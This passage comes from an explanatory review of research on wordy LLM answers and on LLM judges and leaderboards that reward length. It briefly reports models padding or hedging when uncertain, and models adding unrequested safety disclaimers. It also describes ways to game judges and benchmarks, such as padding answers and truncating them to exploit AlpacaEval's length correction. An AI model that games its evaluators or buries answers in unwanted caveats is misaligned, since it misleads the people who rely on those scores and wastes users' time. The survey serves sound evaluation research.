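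To test the measure, Ghafari and colleagues took answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o pad each answer with filler and repetition while keeping the facts. Three people rated the answers' conciseness on a five-point scale and picked the more concise answer in each pair. The researchers compared these judgments with ConCISE scores from four models and with the verdicts of a GPT model that they asked directly about conciseness.

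| Method | Rank correlation with human ratings | Agreement with human choices in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ConCISE with GPT-4o | 0.63 | 90% |
| ConCISE with Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 94% |
| ConCISE with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 94% |
| ConCISE with Mistral Large 2 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Asking a model directly | −0.11 | 39% |

The rank correlation is 1 if two methods put the answers in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. By this measure, asking a model to rate conciseness from 0 to 10 was no help. When asked to pick the more concise of two answers, the model agreed with people less often than random guessing would have.

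This is a striking failure for a judge, since one answer in each pair was deliberately padded. But this was only one test, with one prompt wording for each task. The rating prompt left out the question, which the human raters had, and there is no mention of a check on whether the order of the two answers affected the model's choice. The model might have done much better with a different prompt.

ConCISE's own 94% agreement with people is less impressive than it looks, because Ghafari and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the padded answers "notably longer". A program that always picked the answer with fewer words would probably have agreed with people nearly every time, but they don't report that comparison. A harder test would pair a long answer full of useful content with a shorter one full of filler.

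### What the surplus consists of

Subtracting the shorter answer's length from the longer one's shows how much surplus there is, but not what the surplus contains. Poddar and colleagues studied both its amount and its content. They asked 12 models 1,024 questions from each of five datasets and compared the replies with reference answers, most of them written by people. For questions typed into Bing, the reference answers averaged 23 tokens and GPT-4o mini's replies averaged 128. For questions about tweets, the averages were 4 and 23 tokens.

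Some small models did far worse. Phi-3-mini averaged 1,672 tokens on the tweet questions, with a limit of 2,000. That is 400 times too much, so the model probably failed to stop, which is a different problem from padding.

The researchers sorted the replies into six categories, some of them broad. "Explanation" covers the working before an answer, such as "First, you take 2 and add another 2". "Redundant information" covers closing summaries and rephrased points. "Irrelevant information" ranges from loops to digressions, such as "By the way, I recently read about American recipes" in a reply about Columbus.

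The mix depended on the model. Phi-3 produced a lot of irrelevant text, so the overall figure of 18% for that category may not apply to current models. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 mostly gave minimal answers, which fits GPT-3.5 Turbo's first place on YapBench. Newer models such as GPT-4o mini added more context and explanation.

In about 19% of the replies, the minimal answer didn't come first, usually because the model opened with a pleasantry, so software can't remove the surplus just by cutting each reply off after its first sentence. Software also can't easily sort the surplus by kind. When Poddar and colleagues gave GPT-4o detailed definitions of the categories and asked it to label the text, it scored 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the human labels. The two human annotators scored 0.76 against each other on a similar measure.

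More recent models also add alternative solutions, a kind of surplus that these categories don't quite cover. Hu and colleagues split four 2026 models' replies to hardware questions into core answers, each of which addresses the question on its own, and everything else. The average reply contained four core answers, and GPT-5.4's averaged 5.5. Models also differ in how much they hedge. In the essays Rudnicka and Juzek studied, up to 46% of Claude Haiku 4.5's texts opened with a safety disclaimer, compared with 0.2% of GPT-5.4 Mini's, although GPT-5.4 Mini wrote more.

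### Wordy answers and uncertainty

Models may also write more when they don't know the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call this verbosity compensation and compare it to the way people hesitate. They tested 14 models on five datasets, including questions about research papers, novels and film scripts. Every correct answer had at most three words, and the prompt told the model to be as concise as possible and use a single phrase if it could. They counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose.

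Every model broke this rule on every dataset. Llama-3-70B did so least often, in 13.6% of responses on average, compared with 29.4% for GPT-4o. The abstract's figure of 50.4% for GPT-4 comes from one dataset. The rule is strict enough to count "Pistacia has more species" as verbose, but a model that followed the instructions would have answered in one word.

Zhang and colleagues read the verbose responses that were at least partly wrong, for six combinations of model and dataset, and found five patterns:

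| Pattern | Question | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | What is the size of the dataset? | 3029 | It is very large |
| Repeating the question | Which genus has more species, Dracula or Pistacia? | Dracula | Pistacia has more species |
| Enumeration | What costumes are the teenagers forced to wear? | Bunny costumes | Pig, donkey, rabbit |
| Extra detail | Which NFL player has the best time over 40 yards? | Jakeem Grant | Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds |
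| Extra formatting | What types of activities occur? | Alleged phenomena | "Disappearances folklore", in quotation marks |

The enumeration looks like hedging, because a list of three costumes has three chances to include the right one. The frequency of each pattern varied widely. Repeating the question made up 68% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's cases on a general-knowledge test, while enumeration made up 48% of its cases on research papers. Because the researchers left out verbose answers that were fully correct, these shares don't describe padding in general.

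Concise answers were more accurate than verbose ones, by 12 points on average and in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and dataset. The measure of accuracy was recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response, which if anything favors longer responses. The gap was widest on questions about research papers, at 20 points. In one exception, Claude 3 Haiku's verbose answers scored 9 points higher than its concise ones on one dataset.

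The researchers also measured uncertainty directly in four models. For the three open models, they used perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to the words it produces. For the closed model, they sampled several answers and measured how much the answers differed. Uncertainty rose with length in all four models and rose sharply at around three tokens.

One suggested cause of padding is uncertainty about the answer. A model that knows the answer gives most of the probability to the answer's first word, while an unsure model spreads the probability over many words. A safe, uninformative opening, such as the start of a restated question, can then become the most likely choice, and the model has to keep writing to finish the sentence. This explanation is based on a look at a few examples, so it is more a hypothesis than a finding.

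This doesn't show that wordiness causes errors. The verbose and concise answers respond to different questions, and a hard question could make a model both wordier and more likely to be wrong. Wordiness can still be a useful warning sign. Zhang and colleagues passed a question to a stronger model whenever a weaker one gave a verbose answer, and this worked better than choosing between the two models at random for the same cost. The sign is probably most useful when the model has clear instructions to be brief, because otherwise a long answer may reflect the model's default style rather than uncertainty.

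### When the comparison misleads

YapBench counts everything beyond the baseline as waste, including explanations the reader would welcome. In the replies that Poddar and colleagues sorted, helpful additions and explanations made up more than half of the text outside the minimal answer. This hardly matters when the question is the capital of France, but someone who asks for an unfamiliar command may well want to know what the -l does. Borisov and colleagues plan to add prompts that call for detail, so that a model can't score well just by giving short answers.

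The YapScore formula also doesn't penalise answers for being too short or wrong. A model that answered "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia would get a perfect score of 0, because "Sydney" is shorter than "Canberra". The researchers didn't check correctness because they chose such easy questions. But the extra text can be wrong even if the answer is right. In one of the paper's examples, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly names Mercury as the smallest planet and gives its diameter as 4,879 km, then adds that Pluto, at 2,377 km, is larger. YapBench penalises the length of that sentence but not the mistake.

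A scale that can mark an answer as either too short or too long avoids part of this problem. Under one version of the judge's prompt in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, a judge about to give the middle score of 2 must first consider whether the user would have to come back for missing practical details. If so, the score should be 1.

Many answers are both too long and incomplete, which even this comparison doesn't account for. Hu and colleagues' engineers marked most of the model answers as verbose, yet found that 49% didn't fully cover the accepted human answer. Some of those answers may have offered a different solution that worked just as well.

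ConCISE has trouble detecting content that is dense but unwanted. Suppose the short basil answer went on: "Basil reached Europe from India and gives Genoa's pesto its flavor." This doesn't help someone with wilting basil, but it is hard to shorten. The meaning check compares each shorter version with the original answer, not with the question, and requires names and places to be kept. A version without the sentence would therefore fail the check, and including it would barely lower the score.

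Necessary text can also be mistaken for padding. Ghafari and colleagues, who work at an Australian bank, point out that regulatory disclosures can look redundant even when they are required.

People can also disagree about what a reader wants in a technical answer. Hu and colleagues built a system in which several model roles debate which parts of an answer to cut. It reduced the number of core answers by 37% and the remaining text by 31%. In one case it deleted a block of corrected code because the block only combined two fixes that the answer had already explained. The code was redundant by the researchers' definition, but an engineer might have preferred to keep it and cut the explanations.

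They compared the deleted passages of supporting text with the accepted human answers and found that 97% to 99% had no counterpart there. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a short human answer will omit most of what a model adds, whether or not it is useful.

A model that is terse on YapBench may not be terse elsewhere. GPT-5.1 had a YapIndex of 112, below Gemini 2.5 Flash (211) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (540). But in *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), where models did word associations and completed sentences as if they were consumers, ChatGPT 5.1 wrote substantially more than Gemini 2.5. Human responses were among the shortest.

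An open-ended question may have no short, sufficient answer to compare with. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), eight models wrote arguments on 28 topics with no length limit, and their average response length ranged from 181 words for Grok 4 to 441 for Kimi K3. Among responses of similar length, the models covered nearly the same share of the possible arguments. At least some of Kimi K3's extra words may therefore have been extra arguments, and whether those count as padding depends on how many arguments the reader wanted.

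## Giving judges a padded copy of the same answer

Researchers can also test a judge by giving it a short answer and a padded version of the same answer, then checking which one it picks.

### The repetitive-list test of 2023

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They picked 23 model answers that contained a numbered list, all written in response to MT-Bench, a set of 80 chat questions. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded items before the originals, so a list of five items became a list of ten that made the same five points.

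Three judges compared the padded copies with the originals, and a judge failed if it preferred the padded copy. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). All three reliably called a tie when two answers were identical, so they weren't guessing. The study's standard prompt told judges not to let length influence them, but it also asked them to consider depth and level of detail.

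One answer explained how cells turn genetic information into proteins. The original defined two steps, transcription and translation, and the padded copy defined each twice, with the extra definitions labelled "Transcription rephrased" and "Translation rephrased". GPT-3.5 rated the padded copy more comprehensive and cited the rephrased definitions as a merit. Claude-v1 called it "fuller and more insightful". GPT-4 identified the redundancy and chose the original.

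All three judges are long out of date. The padded copy came first in this example, and if it usually did, some of the failures may be due to a preference for the first answer. On a separate test with pairs of similar answers, Claude-v1 favored the first answer 75% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 50% of the time. GPT-4's low failure rate doesn't show how often it marked padding down, because a tie counted as a pass.

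### Expansion pairs and truncation pairs

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran a larger test on five later judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer to each of 50 questions, then an expanded version meant to add detail and elaboration but no new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178, about 2.8 times as many. Each judge could choose either answer or declare a tie, and Soumik counted a tie as correct.

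The bias score for these expansion pairs is:

bias = P(prefers longer) − P(prefers shorter)

If a judge picks the longer answer in 5 of 10 pairs, picks the shorter in 2 and calls 3 ties, its score is 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3. Scores range from −1, for a judge that always picks the shorter answer, to +1, for one that always picks the longer. A judge can score 0 by always calling a tie or by picking the longer and shorter answers equally often.

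A judge might get a low score just because it favors short answers, so Soumik added 25 truncation pairs. Each pair has a thorough answer, 485 words long on average, and a copy that ends at a sentence break about 40% of the way through. The longer answer is therefore better. These pairs can detect a judge that always favors brevity, but not one that always favors length, since that judge would get every pair right.

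| Judge | Bias toward the longer answer, expansion pairs | Share correct, truncation pairs | Bias toward markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.88 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 1.00 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 1.00 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.96 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 1.00 | +0.68 |

Llama and the two Gemini models rewarded padding. GPT-4o and Claude neither rewarded it nor consistently penalized it. A judge that always penalized padding would have scored −1. Claude preferred the shorter answer in somewhere between 12% and 56% of the pairs, depending on how many ties it called. Soumik describes both Claude and GPT-4o as penalizing filler, but GPT-4o chose the shorter answer only two more times than the longer one.

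With 50 pairs, the margin of error on a score near zero can be as large as 0.28, though it is smaller if the judge calls many ties. The difference between GPT-4o and Claude is four pairs, which is weak evidence that Claude is the stricter judge.

The pairs are also imperfect, because in 16 of the 50 the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so in those cases a preference for the longer text is a preference for the original. These pairs can't account for the whole result. Even if Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the longer text in all 16, they must still have favoured the padded answer in the other 34, Llama by at least six pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro by at least four. Gemini 2.5 Flash might not have favoured the padded answer in those 34.

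Some of the added text may also not have been padding. Ten of the questions asked for creative writing, where a longer story may be better even if it adds no new "facts". Another ten were about mathematics, where elaboration can make a solution easier to follow. A judge with a moderately positive score might therefore sometimes have had a good reason to prefer the longer answer.

Some of Soumik's text contradicts the figures. One of the main claims is that all five judges were biased against the longer answer, but three of them clearly favored it. That claim appears to be left over from an earlier analysis that confused an answer's length with its position. The table gives the corrected scores. Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, so the results are for judges much older than today's.

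### Padding and formatting

Soumik also tested whether judges prefer markdown (headings, bullets and bold text) to plain prose with the same content. Each pair appeared in both orders. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest preference, at +0.76. Soumik writes that this bias exceeded the length bias for every model, but Llama's markdown bias was slightly smaller than its length bias (+0.40 compared with +0.44).

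Two annotators, one of them Soumik, read 30 of the pairs to see whether people share this preference. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The two annotators agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, so their choices were close to random.

Padded answers often have extra formatting, like the bullets in the padded basil answer. Claude Sonnet 4 didn't favor the longer answers, but its markdown score was +0.68, so it might still prefer a padded answer with bullets to a concise one in plain prose. Soumik tested padding and formatting separately, so the results don't show how a judge responds to the combination.

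### Whether reasoning helps

A judge that works through both answers before giving a verdict might notice repetition. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model that can run with or without a "thinking" stage. They took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, and had another model make the worse one wordier.

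| Type of question | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Hard chat questions | 59.45 | 71.89 |
| Reasoning questions | 88.28 | 95.06 |
| Average | 73.86 | 83.48 |

The judge did about ten points better with thinking, but this doesn't show that thinking made it less sensitive to padding. Jayarao and colleagues describe the scores as accuracy in one place and as consistency in another. If they are accuracy scores, the thinking judge may simply be better at finding the right answer. On hard chat questions without padding, it scored 78.78 with thinking and 60.09 without, a gap of nearly 19 points. With padding the gap was about 12, though the two tests didn't use exactly the same questions.

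In Soumik's expansion pairs, by contrast, asking judges for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict moved most of them toward the longer answer. A more elaborate prompt that also asked for scores on five criteria, with each comparison run in both orders, had the same effect.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step analysis | Analysis and criteria, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
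| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

The elaborate prompt's five criteria were accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth, so it gave judges no explicit reason to value concision. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro favored the longer answer less with this prompt, and only slightly.

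The two studies may not conflict. In Jayarao and colleagues' pairs, the padded answer was also the worse one, so a judge could find the fault that made it worse by reasoning carefully. In Soumik's pairs, the padded answer usually had no fault besides the padding. A judge that lists the merits of each answer may even find more to list in the longer one. The kind of reasoning also differed, since Qwen3-4B has a built-in thinking stage while Soumik's judges followed an instruction in the prompt.

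The prompts that made Claude more favorable to longer answers also increased its agreement with human votes. On 400 pairs from MT-Bench, agreement was 58% with the plain prompt, 65% with step-by-step analysis and 69.5% with the elaborate prompt. A developer who chose a prompt by its agreement with human votes could therefore choose one that makes the judge more lenient towards padding.

### Tests on newer judges

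Copying sentences verbatim is an easier way to pad an answer than rewording them, and it may be easier for a judge to spot. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) appended repeated sentences to reference answers in four languages and, unlike Soumik, counted the shorter answer as correct. The judge, a compressed version of the small model Qwen2.5-7B, preferred the padded copy in 7.5% of English comparisons, 17.5% of Arabic and Swahili ones, and 25% of Hindi ones. These figures come from only ten reference answers and 40 verdicts per language, so the difference between English and Hindi is seven verdicts. The judge could also call a tie, so it didn't necessarily penalize the padding in the other 92.5% of English comparisons.

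Other studies have padded an answer that contains an error. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, gave seven judges 2,092 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was correct and the other had a planted flaw, such as a false fact or a missing qualification. They then padded the flawed answer to about twice its length. A judge passed only if it chose the correct answer both before and after the padding.

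Most judges scored above 90% on most of the study's measures. On a harder set of 245 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on the padding test, scoring 74.1 points higher than the worst judge. Some of this gap probably comes from differences in how well judges spot flaws, because a judge that misses the flaw in the unpadded answer also fails the test. The gap between judges in spotting false facts was even larger, at 79.9 points.

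A test that pads only the worse answer also can't distinguish a judge that penalises padding from one that ignores it, because both will choose the better answer. Padding the better answer distinguishes them, because only the judge that penalises padding might switch to the worse one.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) used 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two equally correct and complete answers, one clearer than the other. They padded the less clear answer in one test and the clearer answer in another. The judges included five language models from 2026 (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text.

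To separate bias from chance, Lukassen and colleagues also sent each original prompt twice. They subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed after padding. For example, if padding changed 12% of verdicts and repetition changed 2%, the difference would be 10 percentage points. They called a judge biased only if the lower end of the margin of error for this difference was above 5 points.

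The 2026 language models were less biased overall than the typed decision models, and they hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. But the overall comparison covers twelve tests, including fake citations and emotional language, so it is only indirect evidence about padding. The prompt also told judges to ignore length, and the measure counts any change of verdict as bias, so the ideal judge in this test ignores padding. A judge that switched away from the clearer answer because it was padded would count as biased, just like one that switched to an answer because it was padded.

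A judge can also penalise wordiness too heavily, as *One Bias After Another* (2026) shows with examples among preference models. AllenAI-Llama-8B picked a correct mathematics solution over an incorrect one 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was concise, but 56.2% of the time when another model had rewritten it at two to three times the length. With the longer solution, the rate for DeBERTa, an older model, rose from 49.5% to 83.7%.

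### Answers that differ naturally in length

Padded copies are artificial, so some researchers look for a preference for length among ordinary answers instead. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was practically zero (below 0.011). Norman and colleagues conclude that verbosity bias has become a much smaller practical concern, but they warn against generalizing because they used a single prompt and turned off reasoning in models that have it.

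Length mattered much more in Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Four judges compared summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian, and the longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs. The average correlation between length and verdict was about 0.25. Norman and colleagues also tested two of the judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, so newer models alone can't explain the difference.

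The longer summaries may have won partly because they contained more information. Zarei and colleagues didn't pad anything, and the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When they had the models rewrite the summaries to a fixed length, small differences in length remained, and the longer summary still won about 57% of decided pairs. This shows that length, or something that comes with it, affected the verdicts, but it doesn't show that the judges preferred padding.

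The experiment also shows why a padding test should allow ties. Once the summaries were about the same length, judges that had to pick a winner often chose by position. Reversing the order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Letting judges answer "equal" and having them reflect on each criterion cut the disagreement between orders by 44% to 65%. A judge that found no difference between an answer and its padded copy would also tend to choose by position if it had to pick one.

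### Judges compared with people

If people also prefer longer answers, a judge that favours them may only be reflecting that preference. One check is to look at pairs that people consider equal. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, human annotators rated some comparisons as ties where the judge chose a winner. The judge picked the longer answer in 68.7% of these cases, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. A judge with no preference for length would pick it about half the time.

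GPT-4o-mini favored longer answers 11.3 points more than the human annotators did, and Llama-3.3-70B 9.9 points more, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favored them about 2 points less than the annotators did.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, found the opposite for six judges. They modeled a judge's score as the score people would give plus adjustments for features of the answer:

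judge's score = β × human score + γ₁ × feature 1 + γ₂ × feature 2 + …

A negative γ for length means that the judge rates long answers lower than people's ratings would predict. It was negative for all six judges on both datasets. On BigGen Bench, where people graded single answers, it ranged from −0.39 for GPT-4.1 to −0.83 for GPT-4.1-nano. On 5,000 queries from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two answers, it ranged from −0.54 for GPT-4.1 to −2.05 for GPT-4.1-nano. These results challenge the assumption behind length-controlled win rates, which correct for judges overvaluing length.

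A judge with a negative γ may still score long answers higher, but by less than people do. The data are observational, so something else that tends to come with length could explain the pattern. When Maia Polo and colleagues looked only at technical queries, they found no significant differences between judges and people, though the smaller sample made differences harder to detect.

GPT-4o-mini was a judge in both studies. It favored length more than people did in *PRIMEAPE* but less than people did in Maia Polo and colleagues' analysis, possibly because the latter adjusted for many features at once. The judges in that analysis valued bold text more than people did, and several also gave more credit for structural elements. If long answers tend to have more formatting, the analysis would attribute part of a judge's apparent preference for length to formatting. The two studies also used different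 questions and human raters.

Neither study asked people how concise an answer was. Maia Polo and colleagues included conciseness among their 47 initial features, but a language model supplied the ratings. Such ratings may poorly reflect what people find concise, since they matched human ratings badly in Ghafari and colleagues' small test.

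## How much of a win rate or reward is length

A leaderboard's win rate is the share of questions on which a judge prefers a model's answer to a baseline model's. A reward is the score a preference model gives an answer during training. If the judge or preference model favors long answers, part of the win rate or reward comes from length. Researchers have tried to subtract that part, but longer answers also tend to say more, so a correction for length can also remove credit for content.

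### Raising a win rate by asking for detail

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions like those people typed into an early chatbot demo. GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline, so it scores 50% against itself. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) ran several models with no extra instruction, with "Answer with as much detail as possible", and with a request to be concise but give all the necessary information. The table shows the win rates before and after their correction for length.

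| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | No instruction | No instruction, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt to ask for detail raised Claude 2.1's win rate by more than half. This doesn't prove that the judge rewarded padding, because a model asked for detail will usually add some facts as well as filler, but it did make the AlpacaEval leaderboard easy to game. AlpacaEval's developers originally did not correct for length because people showed a similar preference for longer answers in the data they analyzed.

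### Setting the length term to zero

Dubois and colleagues asked what the win rate would have been if the model's answers had been as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with three terms:

probability that the judge prefers the model = logistic(model term + length term + question term)

- The model term, θₘ − θ_b, is how much better or worse the model is than the baseline overall.
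- The length term is φ × tanh(d / s), where d is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The tanh function levels off at 1, so making a very long answer even longer adds little.
- The question term, (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γ, allows for questions on which the baseline is unusually strong or weak.

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. For example, suppose an invented model has a model term of −0.5, a φ of 1 and a question term of 0. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, and the predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.26), about 56%. With the length term set to zero, the chance is logistic(−0.5), about 38%. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the chances predicted with the length term set to zero, over all 805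 questions.

The correction made the benchmark much harder to game. Across the three prompts, the typical variation in a model's score fell from about 25% of its average to 10%. The rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with only 38 models compared, that increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Closed models, which often wrote shorter answers, mostly moved up the ranking. One version of GPT-4 rose 20 places, while several open models trained on preference data fell. Dubois and colleagues think that developers of open models may have been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

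Correcting for length can create new ways to cheat. Suppose a developer cuts every answer to a few characters, except the good ones that are already about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributes the losses to shortness and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When the researchers tried this with GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the corrected one was 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

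Length control doesn't penalize padding, even when it works perfectly. It estimates one φ for each model from how the judge's verdicts vary with length, without measuring whether the extra words in a particular answer are useful. If the judge preferred the padded basil answer only because it was longer, the correction would turn that preference into a tie.

### Leaderboards based on human votes

People's votes also go to longer answers, so Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, introduced a similar correction in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain how it works. Arena rates models with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength and predicts votes from the difference between the two strengths. Style control adds terms for length and for the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The length feature is based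 on a relative difference:

(tokens in answer A − tokens in answer B) / (tokens in answer A + tokens in answer B)

Dividing the difference between two answers' token counts by their sum gives 0.02 (20/1,020) for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 (20/60) for answers of 40 and 20. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place on hard prompts.

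Arena still used style control in 2026, though not on every leaderboard, and its *FAQ* gives style control as a reason for choosing the Bradley-Terry method. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search leaderboard went back to ordinary ratings in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 Arena added terms for two other biases in one type of vote, including a preference for the answer on the left. Scale AI's competing leaderboard also corrects for length and formatting, and for how long an answer takes to load, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

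Correcting human votes for length is harder to justify than correcting a judge's verdicts. A judge stands in for readers, so any preference for length beyond theirs is an error. But readers who choose the longer answer may have a good reason. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this problem. A worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, and their regression can't separate the two effects.

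### The argument that longer answers win by saying more

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length is mostly a stand-in for information. They divide the quality of an answer into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge finds the answer acceptable. It covers correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer given the question, and it tends to grow with length. The paper assumes the formula and tests it rather than deriving it.

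They measure information mass as conditional entropy, using a formula from quantum mechanics called von Neumann entropy:

H = −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ

The λs are the eigenvalues of a matrix, scaled to add up to 1. For text, the matrix can summarize a language model's internal representations of the words. H is 0 if the representations all point in one direction, and log 4, or 1.39, if they spread evenly over four. Repetition adds little to H because the repeated words' representations point in directions the text already covers. But the paper describes the calculation only briefly and doesn't explain how it takes the question into account, so the figures are hard to check.

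In one experiment, a judge compared GPT-4's answers with the same answers pasted three times over. The tripled versions won less than half the time. Answers written to ramble through trivia also lost heavily. In another experiment, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. The judge was therefore not simply choosing the longer text, although a smaller judge, Llama 3 8B, chose the tripled versions much more often.

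The most serious challenge to length control comes from a comparison with human judgments. Twenty-five people who worked in technology and knew about language models compared GPT-4's ordinary answers with those it gave under three instructions.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Win rate with people | Judge, uncorrected | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
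| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

People preferred the answers in the last row two times out of three, yet the length-controlled win rate puts them slightly below the ordinary answers. The uncorrected win rate was closer to the human win rate in all three rows, and in all six similar comparisons with Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B.

These results don't contradict the higher correlation with Chatbot Arena. Dubois and colleagues compared the ranking of 38 models, mostly with their usual prompts, whereas Hu, Song and colleagues changed the prompt and looked at the size of the win rate. Length control also isn't meant to predict votes on answers of unequal length, since it estimates what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal. Still, the comparison shows that the correction can remove credit for useful content. If one answer includes advice to keep basil in water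 and out of the fridge, while another mentions only the water, the first is longer because it is more complete. A regression that accounts for length but not content will attribute part of that answer's advantage to length and remove it.

But irrelevant facts also add to information mass, so an answer can have more of it without being more useful. The experiment with detailed answers raised length and information together, so it can't show which of them the judge was rewarding. The judge does sometimes overvalue length. When asked whether a tweet was offensive, one model wrote more than 500 words. GPT-4 preferred that answer to a shorter reference answer, but people preferred the shorter one.

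As an alternative to regression, Hu, Song and colleagues built AdapAlpaca, which has five reference answers to each question, in bands from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference in the same band. AdapAlpaca's win rates were within 1.2 points of those from human judges in all nine comparisons. This method avoids lowering scores for length afterwards, but it can miss padding. A 700-word reply to a question that needs one line is compared with a reference that GPT-4 was told to make just as long, and which is probably padded too.

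The method also gives an estimate of how much of a gain in win rate is due to length. The researchers tested three sizes of TÜLU 2 before and after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The training made answers about 40% longer and raised AlpacaEval win rates by 4.7 to 8.3 points. Against references of similar length, the gains were 3.2 to 7.0 points. By this comparison, length accounted for between a sixth and a third of the improvement. These shares are approximate because the two benchmarks use different reference answers.

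### Pairs that differ in one feature

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate length and four other features by changing one at a time. The others were structure (such as list formatting), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). For each of 100 questions per feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. Both versions were rewrites, so a judge comparing them couldn't favor one just because GPT-4o had polished it.

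Three people compared each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers gave the same pairs to four preference models and to three judges: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They calculated two figures:

- Skew is how often a model chooses the exaggerated version.
- Miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the human majority's.

A model can have the same skew towards longer answers as people do and still be badly miscalibrated. If people choose the longer answer in five pairs out of ten and the model chooses it in the other five, both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree on every pair.

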